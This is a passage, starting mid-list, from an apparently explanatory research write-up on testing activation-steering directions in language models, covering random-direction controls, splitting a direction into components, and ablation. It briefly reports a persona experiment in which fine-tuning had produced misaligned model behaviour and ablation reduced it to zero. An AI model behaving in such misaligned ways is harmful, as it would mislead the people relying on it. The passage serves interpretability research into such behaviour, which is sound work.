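3. Repeat this with random directions and with directions for unrelated behaviours, all of the same length.
4. Split a into the part along b and the remainder, and steer with each separately.
5. Ablate each direction and measure both behaviours.

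Step 3 tests whether a direction has a specific effect or just disturbs the model generally. Vectors of equal length may disturb a model by different amounts, so Raj also scaled random directions until they changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real directions did. On new questions, the real directions changed the corresponding behaviours by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while the random ones had almost no effect on them.

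Step 4 tests whether the similarity is responsible for the effect. If a and b have a cosine of 0.5, the component of a along b accounts for only a quarter of a's squared length, and the transfer may come entirely from the rest. The persona experiment included a test of this kind for ablation. The directions removed during fine-tuning had an average cosine of 0.565 with a direction for the model's usual assistant character, so removing them might have worked by damaging that character. But ablating only the part of them orthogonal to the assistant direction still reduced misalignment to zero, so the shared component was not needed for the effect.

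The measurements should also cover the kind of output the claim is about. Raj found that steering towards and away from hallucination had the intended effects on multiple-choice questions, but in free text, steering in either direction raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. A transfer measured only on multiple-choice answers may therefore not appear in what a model writes in conversation.
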